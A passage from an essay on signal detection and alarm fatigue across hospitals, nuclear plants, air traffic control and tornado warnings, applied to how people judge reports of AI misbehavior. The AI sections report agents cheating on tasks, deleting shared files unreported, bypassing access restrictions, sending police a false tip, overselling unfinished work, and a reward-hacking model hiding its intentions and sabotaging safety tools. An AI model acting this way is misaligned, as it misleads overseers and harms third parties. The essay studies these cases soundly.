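| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | 12% and 10% | 90% and 10% |
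| d′ and c | 0.1 and 1.2 | 2.6 and 0 |

The two columns could also describe one nurse who at first answered every reading that seemed real and learned over a year to judge which ones needed action. Her d′ rises from 1.5 to 2.6 if the signal is a need for action, but falls from 2.6 to 0.1, an almost total loss of sensitivity, if the signal is an abnormal reading. She still reaches nine out of ten patients who need her, and makes about 300 fewer trips. A researcher who counted only her responses to valid alarms would mistake her growing expertise for severe alarm fatigue.

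For most purposes, it is better to define the signal as a need for action, but whether action is needed depends on how far ahead the reviewer looks. A dip that needs no action in the next ten minutes may be the first sign that a child is getting worse. If the nurse decides to stay away, a reviewer who considers only those ten minutes would call that a correct rejection, while one who considers the whole night might call it a miss.

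### AI misbehavior that did little harm

Much of the AI misbehavior that people now report is real but did little damage. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents, systems that carry out work on their own, cheat on ordinary tasks, with the score averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

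OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was also 4.1 percent, the confidence interval is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Some incidents have affected real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In one case, Fortune reported in October 2026, Claude sent the Philadelphia police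 a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The most ordinary cases involve poor work that a system presents as good. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes systems that oversell their progress, play down problems, and stop early while implying that they have finished. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, bases this mainly on his own work with two Claude models. When he asked whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. He says he gives them unusually hard tasks, often with little supervision, so most users will see less of this.

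Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79 percent of them, significant in 17 percent and severe in 3 percent. Nobody has verified the reports. People may also be more likely to post about a deleted database than about a sloppy summary, so typical misbehavior could be even milder.

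Scoring a reader's reactions to such a collection requires first choosing what counts as a signal. The collection contains 121 signals if only severe harm counts, and 739 if significant harm counts too. If any misbehavior counts, every accurate report is a signal. A reader who took one report in seven seriously would then have a hit rate of only 14 percent, even if she had picked out every severe case. She would have no measurable false-alarm rate, and therefore no d′, because the collection leaves out all the occasions when the systems behaved properly.

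A report can also be actionable for one person and not for another. The false police tip gave Anthropic a reason to restrict what Claude could do on live websites, and gave the police a reason to check for machine-written tips. Most newspaper readers had no action to take, so ignoring the report was a correct rejection for them, though it would have been a miss for an engineer at Anthropic.

### "It held" and "it almost failed"

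Incidents can be harmless for different reasons. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, which could hardly have hurt anyone. But the false tip could have taken detectives' time away from a murder case if nobody had recognized it as spam. That makes it closer to a near miss, an event that could have ended badly but didn't because of luck or a safeguard.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to rate the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and escaped by luck. People rated the manager much the same after a lucky escape as after a success. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through weather that could damage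 it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone was told the same probability of damage.

How people interpret a near miss can reverse this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

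Real evidence can support both interpretations. Suppose engineers believe that an AI agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and that a safeguard fails to stop it 10 percent of the time. They expect harm once in 100,000 tasks. Over the next 10,000 tasks, the agent makes ten harmful attempts and the safeguard stops them all. An engineer who thinks "it held" might reasonably lower her estimate of the safeguard's failure rate to 5 percent. If she changes nothing else, she will conclude that harm is half as likely as before. But attempts were ten times as common as she had believed. If she updates both estimates, she should expect harm once in 20,000 tasks, which is five times the risk she originally estimated, even though the safeguard worked every time.

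### Ordinary defects or early signs

People disagree about what the harmless cases mean for more capable systems. According to Greenblatt, many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe that current systems try to do what they are supposed to. Someone with that view can treat overselling and cheating as ordinary bugs that developers will find and fix. Some of Gray Swan's results fit this view. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, compared with 4.1 percent for its successor, Opus 5.5.

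Some cheating may also come from confusion about the rules. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. They often described the cheating as allowed, which the institute thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. If so, clearer instructions might fix the problem.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the opposing view, that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. One reason to expect this comes from Greenblatt, who suspects that training rewards work that looks successful, so systems learn to make their work look good when graders can't easily check it. He doesn't think that current systems are pursuing a coherent hostile goal, but he argues that a much more capable system with the same habit could tamper with the evidence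 people use to judge it, and might eventually take control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

An experiment supports part of this argument. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do those things. Minor cheating can therefore lead to worse behavior. The researchers had given the model information about how to cheat, so it is less clear how often this happens in normal training.

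"More dangerous with capability" could mean that more capable systems cheat more often, or that each instance of cheating does more harm. AISI's researchers found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and CyberScoop reports that they blame training methods. But they also think that more proficient models could cheat more effectively. The cheating rate fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between the two Claude models, a factor of about 3.4. Total harm would still rise if the newer model did four times as many tasks, or if each instance of cheating did four times as much harm.

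Developers can test whether a model misbehaved because it misunderstood the situation by making the stakes clearer. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises, and described the behavior as misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, never hid their actions and sometimes tried to stop. But when the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Confusion alone doesn't explain that well, although the model may still have doubted that the situation was real.

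Tasks that are hard to check would better test Greenblatt's argument. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks is compatible with both predictions. Researchers could use tasks that seem uncheckable to the system but have flaws or answers the researchers know in advance. If cheating disappears from ordinary tasks but persists on these, developers have fixed only the part of the problem they can see.

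Researchers could also test whether models that cheat more in Gray Swan's scenarios behave worse in separate, high-stakes tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, so a correlation might show only that some companies work harder on safety in general. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same model, only one of which has been trained not to cheat on small tasks. If that training also reduced sabotage and deception in high-stakes tests, small cases of cheating would be useful warnings of more serious misbehavior. If it reduced only the small cases, it would remove those warnings without making the model less dangerous.

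## Alarms and warnings in industry, air traffic control and weather

The nuclear industry had a warning eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in a memo that at full power the water might well have dropped below the top of the core. Yet according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what the operators should have done. The harmless outcome was weak evidence of how the reactor would behave at full power, just as incidents with weak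 AI systems are weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

### A hundred alarms and a hot pipe

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

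Over 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. One operator, Craig Faust, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The plant's designers had recognized that too many alarms would be dangerous but never fixed the problem.

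This was overload, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them. Even an operator on her first day would be unable to keep up, and the problem ends when the alarms slow down. Alarm fatigue, by contrast, is learned: after months of alarms that required no action, an operator may disregard a single alarm on a quiet night.

The operators at Three Mile Island had also learned to disregard a warning sign. The drain pipe below the relief valve heats up when that valve is open, and one procedure required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe reached 130°F. A slight leak had kept the pipe well above that temperature for weeks, and nobody had closed the backup valve. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of about 230°F and thought the heat was left over from the relief valve's normal opening.

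In signal detection terms, the leak had moved the noise curve toward the signal curve, because it made the pipe hot even during normal running. An operator who ignored a reading of 200°F was adjusting to a gauge that had become less informative, and repairing the leak would have helped more than urging him to take high readings seriously. But 285°F was far above the usual readings, so operators could still have used the gauge to detect the open valve.

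The emergency pumps had started automatically, and the operators' most damaging mistake was to cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They did this because their training had taught them to fear overfilling the system. The Commission concluded that without that cut, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The operators had seen the falling pressure but misunderstood it, so neither overload nor fatigue explains the mistake.

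Overload was more extreme at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which exploded in July 1994. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and judge, the two could have dealt with at most 132, less than half. Operators who leave half of their alarms unread seem to lose sensitivity by the standard formulas, even if they judge the rest as well as before. The same is true of the nurse who doesn't notice some of her alarms.

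HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise reports that the number of alarms made the operators less effective. It also lists screens that gave no overview of the process, attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Similarly, a panel light at Three Mile Island showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close. Such indicators would have misled even operators who had never heard a false alarm.

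Accident reports are good evidence of how things can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because investigators seldom study the alarm floods that operators handled well. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before 1979 without a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island. Investigators also know afterward which of the hundred alarms mattered, so the right response looks more obvious to them than it did to the operators at the time.

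### Every alarm must need a response

Two documents have since shaped how engineers design alarms for industrial plants. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, was first published in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). If the operator has nothing to do, the message should not be an alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both documents for a similar definition.

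This rule applies to kinds of alarm, and a kind that has needed no action so far may still include a rare emergency. A short record without emergencies can't exclude one, just as 50 harmless AI incidents can't exclude a catastrophe. For example, an engineer who applied the rule to the children's ward in Philadelphia might start by removing the heart-rate alarms, since none of those in the 2015 study needed action, but a later one could signal an emergency. Engineers who understand the equipment may be able to exclude rare emergencies by other means. Clinicians have a harder task because the same heart rate can be harmless in one child and dangerous in another.

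The guidance also includes benchmark rates for a single operator:

| Situation | Benchmark |
| --- | --- |
| Steady running, long-term average | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Most that an operator can manage, long-term average | 12 alarms an hour |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms |
| Alarm flood | Starts above 10 alarms in 10 minutes, ends below 5 |

The figures for steady running and upsets come from EEMUA 191, as reported by the automation company ABB. A comparison by IChemE (2021) lists nearly the same figures for the international standard IEC 62682. At Milford Haven, alarms came at about 25 times the limit for an upset. Hospitals can exceed the benchmarks on an ordinary day. In the San Francisco intensive care units, each occupied bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, so a nurse with two such patients would hear nearly 16 an hour.

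The magazine Chemical Engineering reports that these benchmarks rest largely on the practical experience of companies that sat on the committees, so 12 alarms an hour isn't a measured point at which people start to miss them. A plant could meet the target by setting every limit further from normal, but this stricter criterion for sounding an alarm would delay or silence some real warnings. Asking what the operator should do about each alarm is a better way to decide which ones to remove.

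### Controllers who act before the alert

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. They used the tracks to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response and how long that took. They also recorded whether the aircraft came too close.

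Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones more slowly or less often, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. In Wickens and Colcombe's simulation, by contrast, student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that controllers watch the traffic themselves and had often acted on a conflict before the system warned them. An alert that arrives after the controller has turned one of the aircraft can't affect that decision, however unreliable earlier alerts have been.

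That also makes the study a weak test of how controllers respond to an alert about a conflict they have overlooked. About 263 of the alerts were true. If controllers had already acted in 80 percent of those cases, only about 53 alerts, or roughly ten per facility, would test whether they heed a warning. With so few alerts, it would be hard to tell a facility where controllers ignored three from one where they ignored one. The study is good evidence that false alerts had not damaged the controllers' work as a whole, but it can't exclude a cry-wolf effect in the rare cases where controllers need the alert.

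Other counts of unnecessary alerts vary widely, partly because researchers define them differently. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts for en route traffic and 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts. These estimates relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they could have included alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

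*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. The paper warns that frequent false alerts might lead controllers to disregard alerts that share the same sound. But the controllers also had several accurate tools for anticipating conflicts, and the two real alerts were too few to measure how well they responded to real ones.

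### Tornado warnings

Most people have much less information when they hear a tornado warning. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Its "false alarm ratio" is the share of warnings that are false, or one minus the positive predictive value. The false-alarm rate used to calculate d′ is a different measure, and would require a count of the storms that forecasters correctly left without a warning.

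Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado). After adjustment for other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. A later review cites a higher figure from their work, a 29 to 40 percent increase in casualties where false alarms are common.

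*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), which contains the review, points out that casualties are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter. For example, places where tornadoes are harder to detect may have both more false alarms and later warnings of real tornadoes, which could raise casualties even if people there respond to warnings as readily as people elsewhere. Simmons and Sutter's model could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

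Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done during recent warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But a county's actual ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were. People might have become less responsive without being able to estimate how often alarms were false, or counties with high ratios might differ in some other way that affects behavior.

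Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and got different results. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier survey, perceived and actual ratios were unrelated, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter. Sheltering may affect perception rather than the reverse, if people who shelter at every warning notice more of the times when nothing happens.

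*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to hypothetical future warnings. People may act differently when a siren sounds. On balance, the evidence suggests that false alarms have some effect on tornado casualties, but the surveys do not show that people shelter less because they have noticed the false alarms.

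After a devastating tornado in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. Forecasters then became more reluctant to issue warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of warnings that were false fell from 73 to 70 percent, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75 to 58 percent. For every 1,000 tornadoes, forecasters missed about 170 more and issued about 675 fewer false warnings.

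One meteorologist told The Christian Science Monitor that skill had not changed and that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". The figures don't quite fit a pure criterion shift. If forecasters assess ten storms without a tornado for every one with a tornado, their d′ in the standard model falls from 1.5 to 1.3. If d′ had stayed at 1.5, a criterion strict enough to cut detection to 58 percent would have reduced the share of warnings that were false to about 62 percent, not 70. Forecasters may still have been as skilled as before. The year 2011 had many violent tornadoes, which are easier to detect than weak ones, so a change in the storms could have lowered d′.

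### Why false alarms matter more to some people

Controllers can check an alarm against radar, and nurses can check it against what they know about the patient. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once students could check each alarm against accurate data. A household that receives a weather warning can look at the sky or turn on the television, but at night or during a power cut the warning may be its only information. False alarms should therefore weaken responses more at night than by day. Researchers could test this by comparing nighttime and daytime responses within the same county.

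Some warnings also take more time to respond to than others. A controller can check an alert by looking at the radar screen, while a family that takes a tornado warning seriously has to stop what it is doing and shelter. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. That is a little under an hour per person per year, though many people didn't shelter for all of it.

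Even when a warning is accurate, the tornado rarely hits a particular house. If 27 percent of warnings are followed by a tornado, and the tornado strikes one in 500 of the warned homes, each home has about a 1 in 1,850 chance of being hit per warning. If the share of accurate warnings rises to 30 percent, as it did by 2015, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,670. Under the formula for the best criterion, a household with a d′ of 2 should respond to that change by moving its cutoff only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Such households in two counties where 60 and 80 percent of warnings are false should set their cutoffs about a third of a standard deviation apart. Surveys may disagree partly because most differences in false alarm rates between counties give people little reason to behave differently.

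Warning a smaller area could help more than a modest cut in the false alarm ratio. If forecasters warned half as many homes and still covered the tornado's path, each warned home would be twice as likely to be hit, even if the false alarm ratio stayed the same. People would also spend roughly half as much time under warnings.

People also respond differently depending on whether they can see why an alarm was false. A nurse who finds a slipped sensor can reattach it and has no reason to distrust the next alarm from another child. But Trainor and colleagues note that no official system tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. A family that hears a siren and sees only rain can't tell whether the forecasters misread the radar, the storm weakened or a tornado touched down ten miles away. They may count all three as false alarms, although the warning was accurate in the last case.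 A newspaper reader who hears nothing more about an AI incident is in a similar position, while a developer who can inspect the system's records is more like the controller with a radar screen.

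## Trials of ways to restore responses

If a nurse misses emergencies because she has become stricter about which alarms to answer, changing her expectations or the consequences of a miss should raise her hit rate, though she will also make more unnecessary trips. If she can no longer tell real alarms from false ones, she needs better judgment or better evidence, which might come from rest, training or a clearer display. Trials of remedies therefore also provide evidence about why she was missing emergencies.

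A trial that counts only hits can't show why the hit rate fell, even if the rate recovers. Suppose the nurse whose hit rate fell from 84 to 50 percent lowers her cutoff by one standard deviation at a manager's urging. Her hit rate returns to 84 percent whether she had become stricter or her d′ had dropped to 1. If she had only become stricter, her false-alarm rate rises from 2.3 to 16 percent, its original level. If her d′ had dropped, it rises from 16 to 50 percent.

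### Fewer alarms

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to remove alarms that needed no action. The staff concentrated on low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves. They widened the alarm limits from 90–95 percent oxygen saturation to 86–97 percent, doubled the delay before an alarm sounded to 20 seconds, and tried a new sensor. These alarms fell from 14 to 5 an hour for each infant. In later checks, with the old sensor back in use, the rate was 6 an hour. The paper also cites a project by Johnson and colleagues that made similar changes and cut low-oxygen alarms that needed no action by 78 percent.

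Fewer alarms don't necessarily mean better responses. The Mayo team surveyed staff rather than timing nurses' responses, and about half replied. The share who had seen a delayed response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue fell from 37 percent before the project to 34 percent after it, and the share who had seen a patient harmed fell from 9 to 3 percent. Either change could be due to chance. But if staff counted incidents from before the project in the second survey, the answers could hardly have improved much. The clearest gain was in the share who reported parents worrying about slow responses, which fell from 51 to 32 percent.

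The project may also have removed a few useful alarms. In an hour of observation before the changes, 3 of 131 alarms that stopped by themselves had needed intervention. If the alarms that disappeared were typical, each infant had about five fewer alarms a day that staff would previously have acted on. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, and a separate high-priority alarm still covered saturation below 80 percent. The infants spent half their time in the target oxygen range both before and after the changes, so average oxygen control apparently did not worsen, but there could still have been a few long episodes outside that range.

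Even if the nurses had begun responding faster, the reason would be unclear. They might have started to take alarms more seriously, or they might have had fewer trips to make. Timing responses to actionable and nonactionable alarms separately would help explain the change. A more lenient criterion or a lighter workload should speed up responses to both, while better discrimination should widen the difference between their response times.

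### Bursts of common targets

In laboratory trials, researchers can count false alarms as well as hits. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that only one of the seven increased detection, and that it also increased false alarms.

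The successful method was to insert bursts of searches in which targets were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a design in which people searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage without feedback, and 2 percent of the bags contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 extra bags interrupted the search. Half of the extra bags contained a target, and people learned after each one whether they had been right. They then missed no more targets among the ordinary bags than in the bursts. False alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, as expected if the bursts only made people more willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were, because they got feedback only then.

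Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues produced the same change without adding any targets. The experimenters falsely told people that they had missed a target in 20 percent of the displays they had correctly rejected, and hits and false alarms both rose. This is good evidence that expectations drive much of the low-prevalence effect, because the displays had not changed.

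In two later studies, one of cytologists screening for cervical cancer and one of newly trained airport screeners, bursts made both groups' criteria more lenient and also raised their d′. Chen and Howe think bursts improve d′ only in tasks where the rarity of targets had lowered it. The feedback may also have taught people more about what the targets looked like, in which case the bursts worked partly as training. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen trials, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

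A simpler remedy for some misses is to let people correct their last answer. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) did this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, many of the misses disappeared, because the searchers had seen the target but pressed "absent" too quickly out of habit. Other researchers did not replicate this result, especially in harder searches, so such slips probably explain few misses in difficult work like reading mammograms.

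### Planted targets

An employer can also scatter known targets through the ordinary work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, one in ten of which contained a T. They mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each one. Students found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the planted ones, and the method worked about as well as a burst.

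When students had to look for either a T or an O, planting only one of the letters did not help them find the other. Chen and Howe report a similar limit from 2007. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students in one experiment. Planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Students failed to look at the target in 12.5 percent of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8 percent. They looked at the target but didn't report it in about 12 percent, down from 14, but this change was not significant. They inspected about as many objects as before but looked earlier at those that resembled the more frequently planted target.

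False alarms stayed so close to zero in all four experiments that the researchers could not calculate d′ or the criterion. They took the steady false-alarm rate as a sign of better sensitivity, but that inference is weak because a more lenient criterion could produce the same rise in hits while raising a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to only about 1.8 percent, which would be easy to overlook. The eye movements are stronger evidence of better sensitivity because they indicate that students searched in better places, not just that they said yes more readily.

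In the last experiment, students who got no feedback still found more of the frequently planted target, presumably because it seemed more common. Students who got feedback also got better at finding the target that the experimenters planted less often.

Planted targets have greater drawbacks when people find it hard to tell targets from harmless objects. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the breast screening system in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Students searched for fuzzy disks, representing tumors, that appeared in 4 percent of the images. In the alternative system, only one student read each image at first. The time saved was spent on planted images that all contained a disk, which raised the share of images with a target to 44 percent. The students knew about the planted images, as radiologists would have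 to.

Chen and Howe compared planted cases with a second reader. With planted cases, the hit rate probably rose, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and d′ was much the same under both systems. If the hit rate rose by ten percentage points, readers would find four more tumors per 1,000 images and raise about 125 more false alarms. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Their readers were students, and only 13 or 14 of them did the initial reading under each system, so the result is imprecise. The study also doesn't show that planted cases are useless, because it didn't compare them with a single reader working alone.

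### Threat images and breaks at airports

Airports also use planted targets, adding pictures of threats to X-rays of real bags. The software, called threat image projection, tells the screener afterward that the threat was a test. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the share of bags with an added threat at about 1 to 4 percent. That is far below the share in the laboratory trials and close to the 2 percent at which Wolfe and colleagues needed bursts to keep misses down.

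Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used the system detected more threats than airports that did not. The two groups of airports may also have differed in training or equipment. Without their false-alarm rates, it's impossible to tell whether screeners got better at distinguishing threats from harmless items or just stopped more bags.

Screeners can also learn to recognize added images by signs that they are fake rather than by the threats they show. At one European airport, screeners caught 88 percent of the added images, but according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 34 percent of the images looked unrealistic. In some, a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. If screeners caught all the unrealistic images because they looked odd, they caught only about 82 percent of the others. However,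 Buser compared scores on added images with the results of covert tests, in which people try to carry real threats through the checkpoint, and concluded that the scores can be a valid measure of detection.

Buser also tested rest breaks. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected X-rays for an hour, some continuously and others with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Breaks made no difference to hits, false alarms or sensitivity. A half-hour break had restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, but these screeners' sensitivity had not declined, so breaks could not restore it. Screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, which might matter over months of such work.

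The share of bags with a threat had a much clearer effect. Screeners had more hits and more false alarms when half of the bags contained a threat than when one in eight did. They knew the share in advance, yet the difference in false alarms still grew over the first 40 minutes. Experience seems to have moved their criterion in a way that the instructions alone had not. Telling people that serious cases are more common than they think may therefore be less effective than letting them encounter some.

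### Remedies for readers of AI incident reports

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on reactions to AI misbehavior. A company could try severity grades, planted reports and a second reader with the staff who review its incident reports. Testing the remedies on the general public would be harder, because no one assigns people reports to read or records which ones they dismiss.

Severity grades would work like the high- and low-priority alarms on a patient monitor. A grade assigned by someone who has examined the system's records gives other readers better evidence and can improve their discrimination between serious and minor reports. But a serious report with a low grade may get no attention. To estimate how often serious reports are graded low, the company could fully investigate a random sample of low-graded reports. If a sample of 300 contained no serious reports, the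 true share of serious reports among all those graded low would probably be below 1 percent.

Planted reports would show reviewers some of the misses they otherwise never hear about. But planting only the T did not improve detection of the O, so invented reports of deception may not help reviewers notice other kinds of misbehavior.

Measuring each reviewer would also take many reports. Buser found that airports need about 100 added images per screener for a reasonably reliable score. If the same number applies to incident reports and 2 percent of them were planted, a reviewer would have to read 5,000 reports to see 100 planted ones. If one in six were planted, as in the experiment with Ts, 600 would be enough, but the reviewer would probably flag more harmless reports as well. A separate exercise in which half of the reports are serious would be quicker. When Peltier and Becker tested 141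 students, those who searched well when targets were common also tended to search well when they were rare, with a correlation of 0.67. The company should record how many harmless reports its reviewers flag before and after any such program. Otherwise it won't know whether they have become better at telling serious reports from harmless ones or are only more willing to flag reports.

The evidence on second readers is mixed. In the 2007 experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a later experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets in simulated mammograms than single readers did. The benefit depends on how much the two readers' mistakes overlap. If each reader independently misses 30 percent of serious reports, both will miss 9 percent of them, but this rises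 to 20 percent if the second reader misses two-thirds of the reports the first one missed.

Reviewers can also divide the work. Menneer and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different kind than when one person looked for every kind. One reviewer could read incident reports for signs that a system had concealed its actions, and another for signs that it had kept access it should have lost. But they would no longer check each other's work, so if the first reviewer missed a sign of concealment, it would probably go unnoticed.

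## How people have reacted to AI misbehavior

In American polls, worry about AI has mostly risen since 2021. But pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, and a person can grow more worried about her job while losing interest in stories about AI systems that cheat or break out of tests.

### General worry about AI

Pew Research Center has asked US adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the percentage who chose each answer.

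| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Since then, the share of people who are mainly concerned has stayed between 50 and 52 percent. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes since 2023 could be due to chance.

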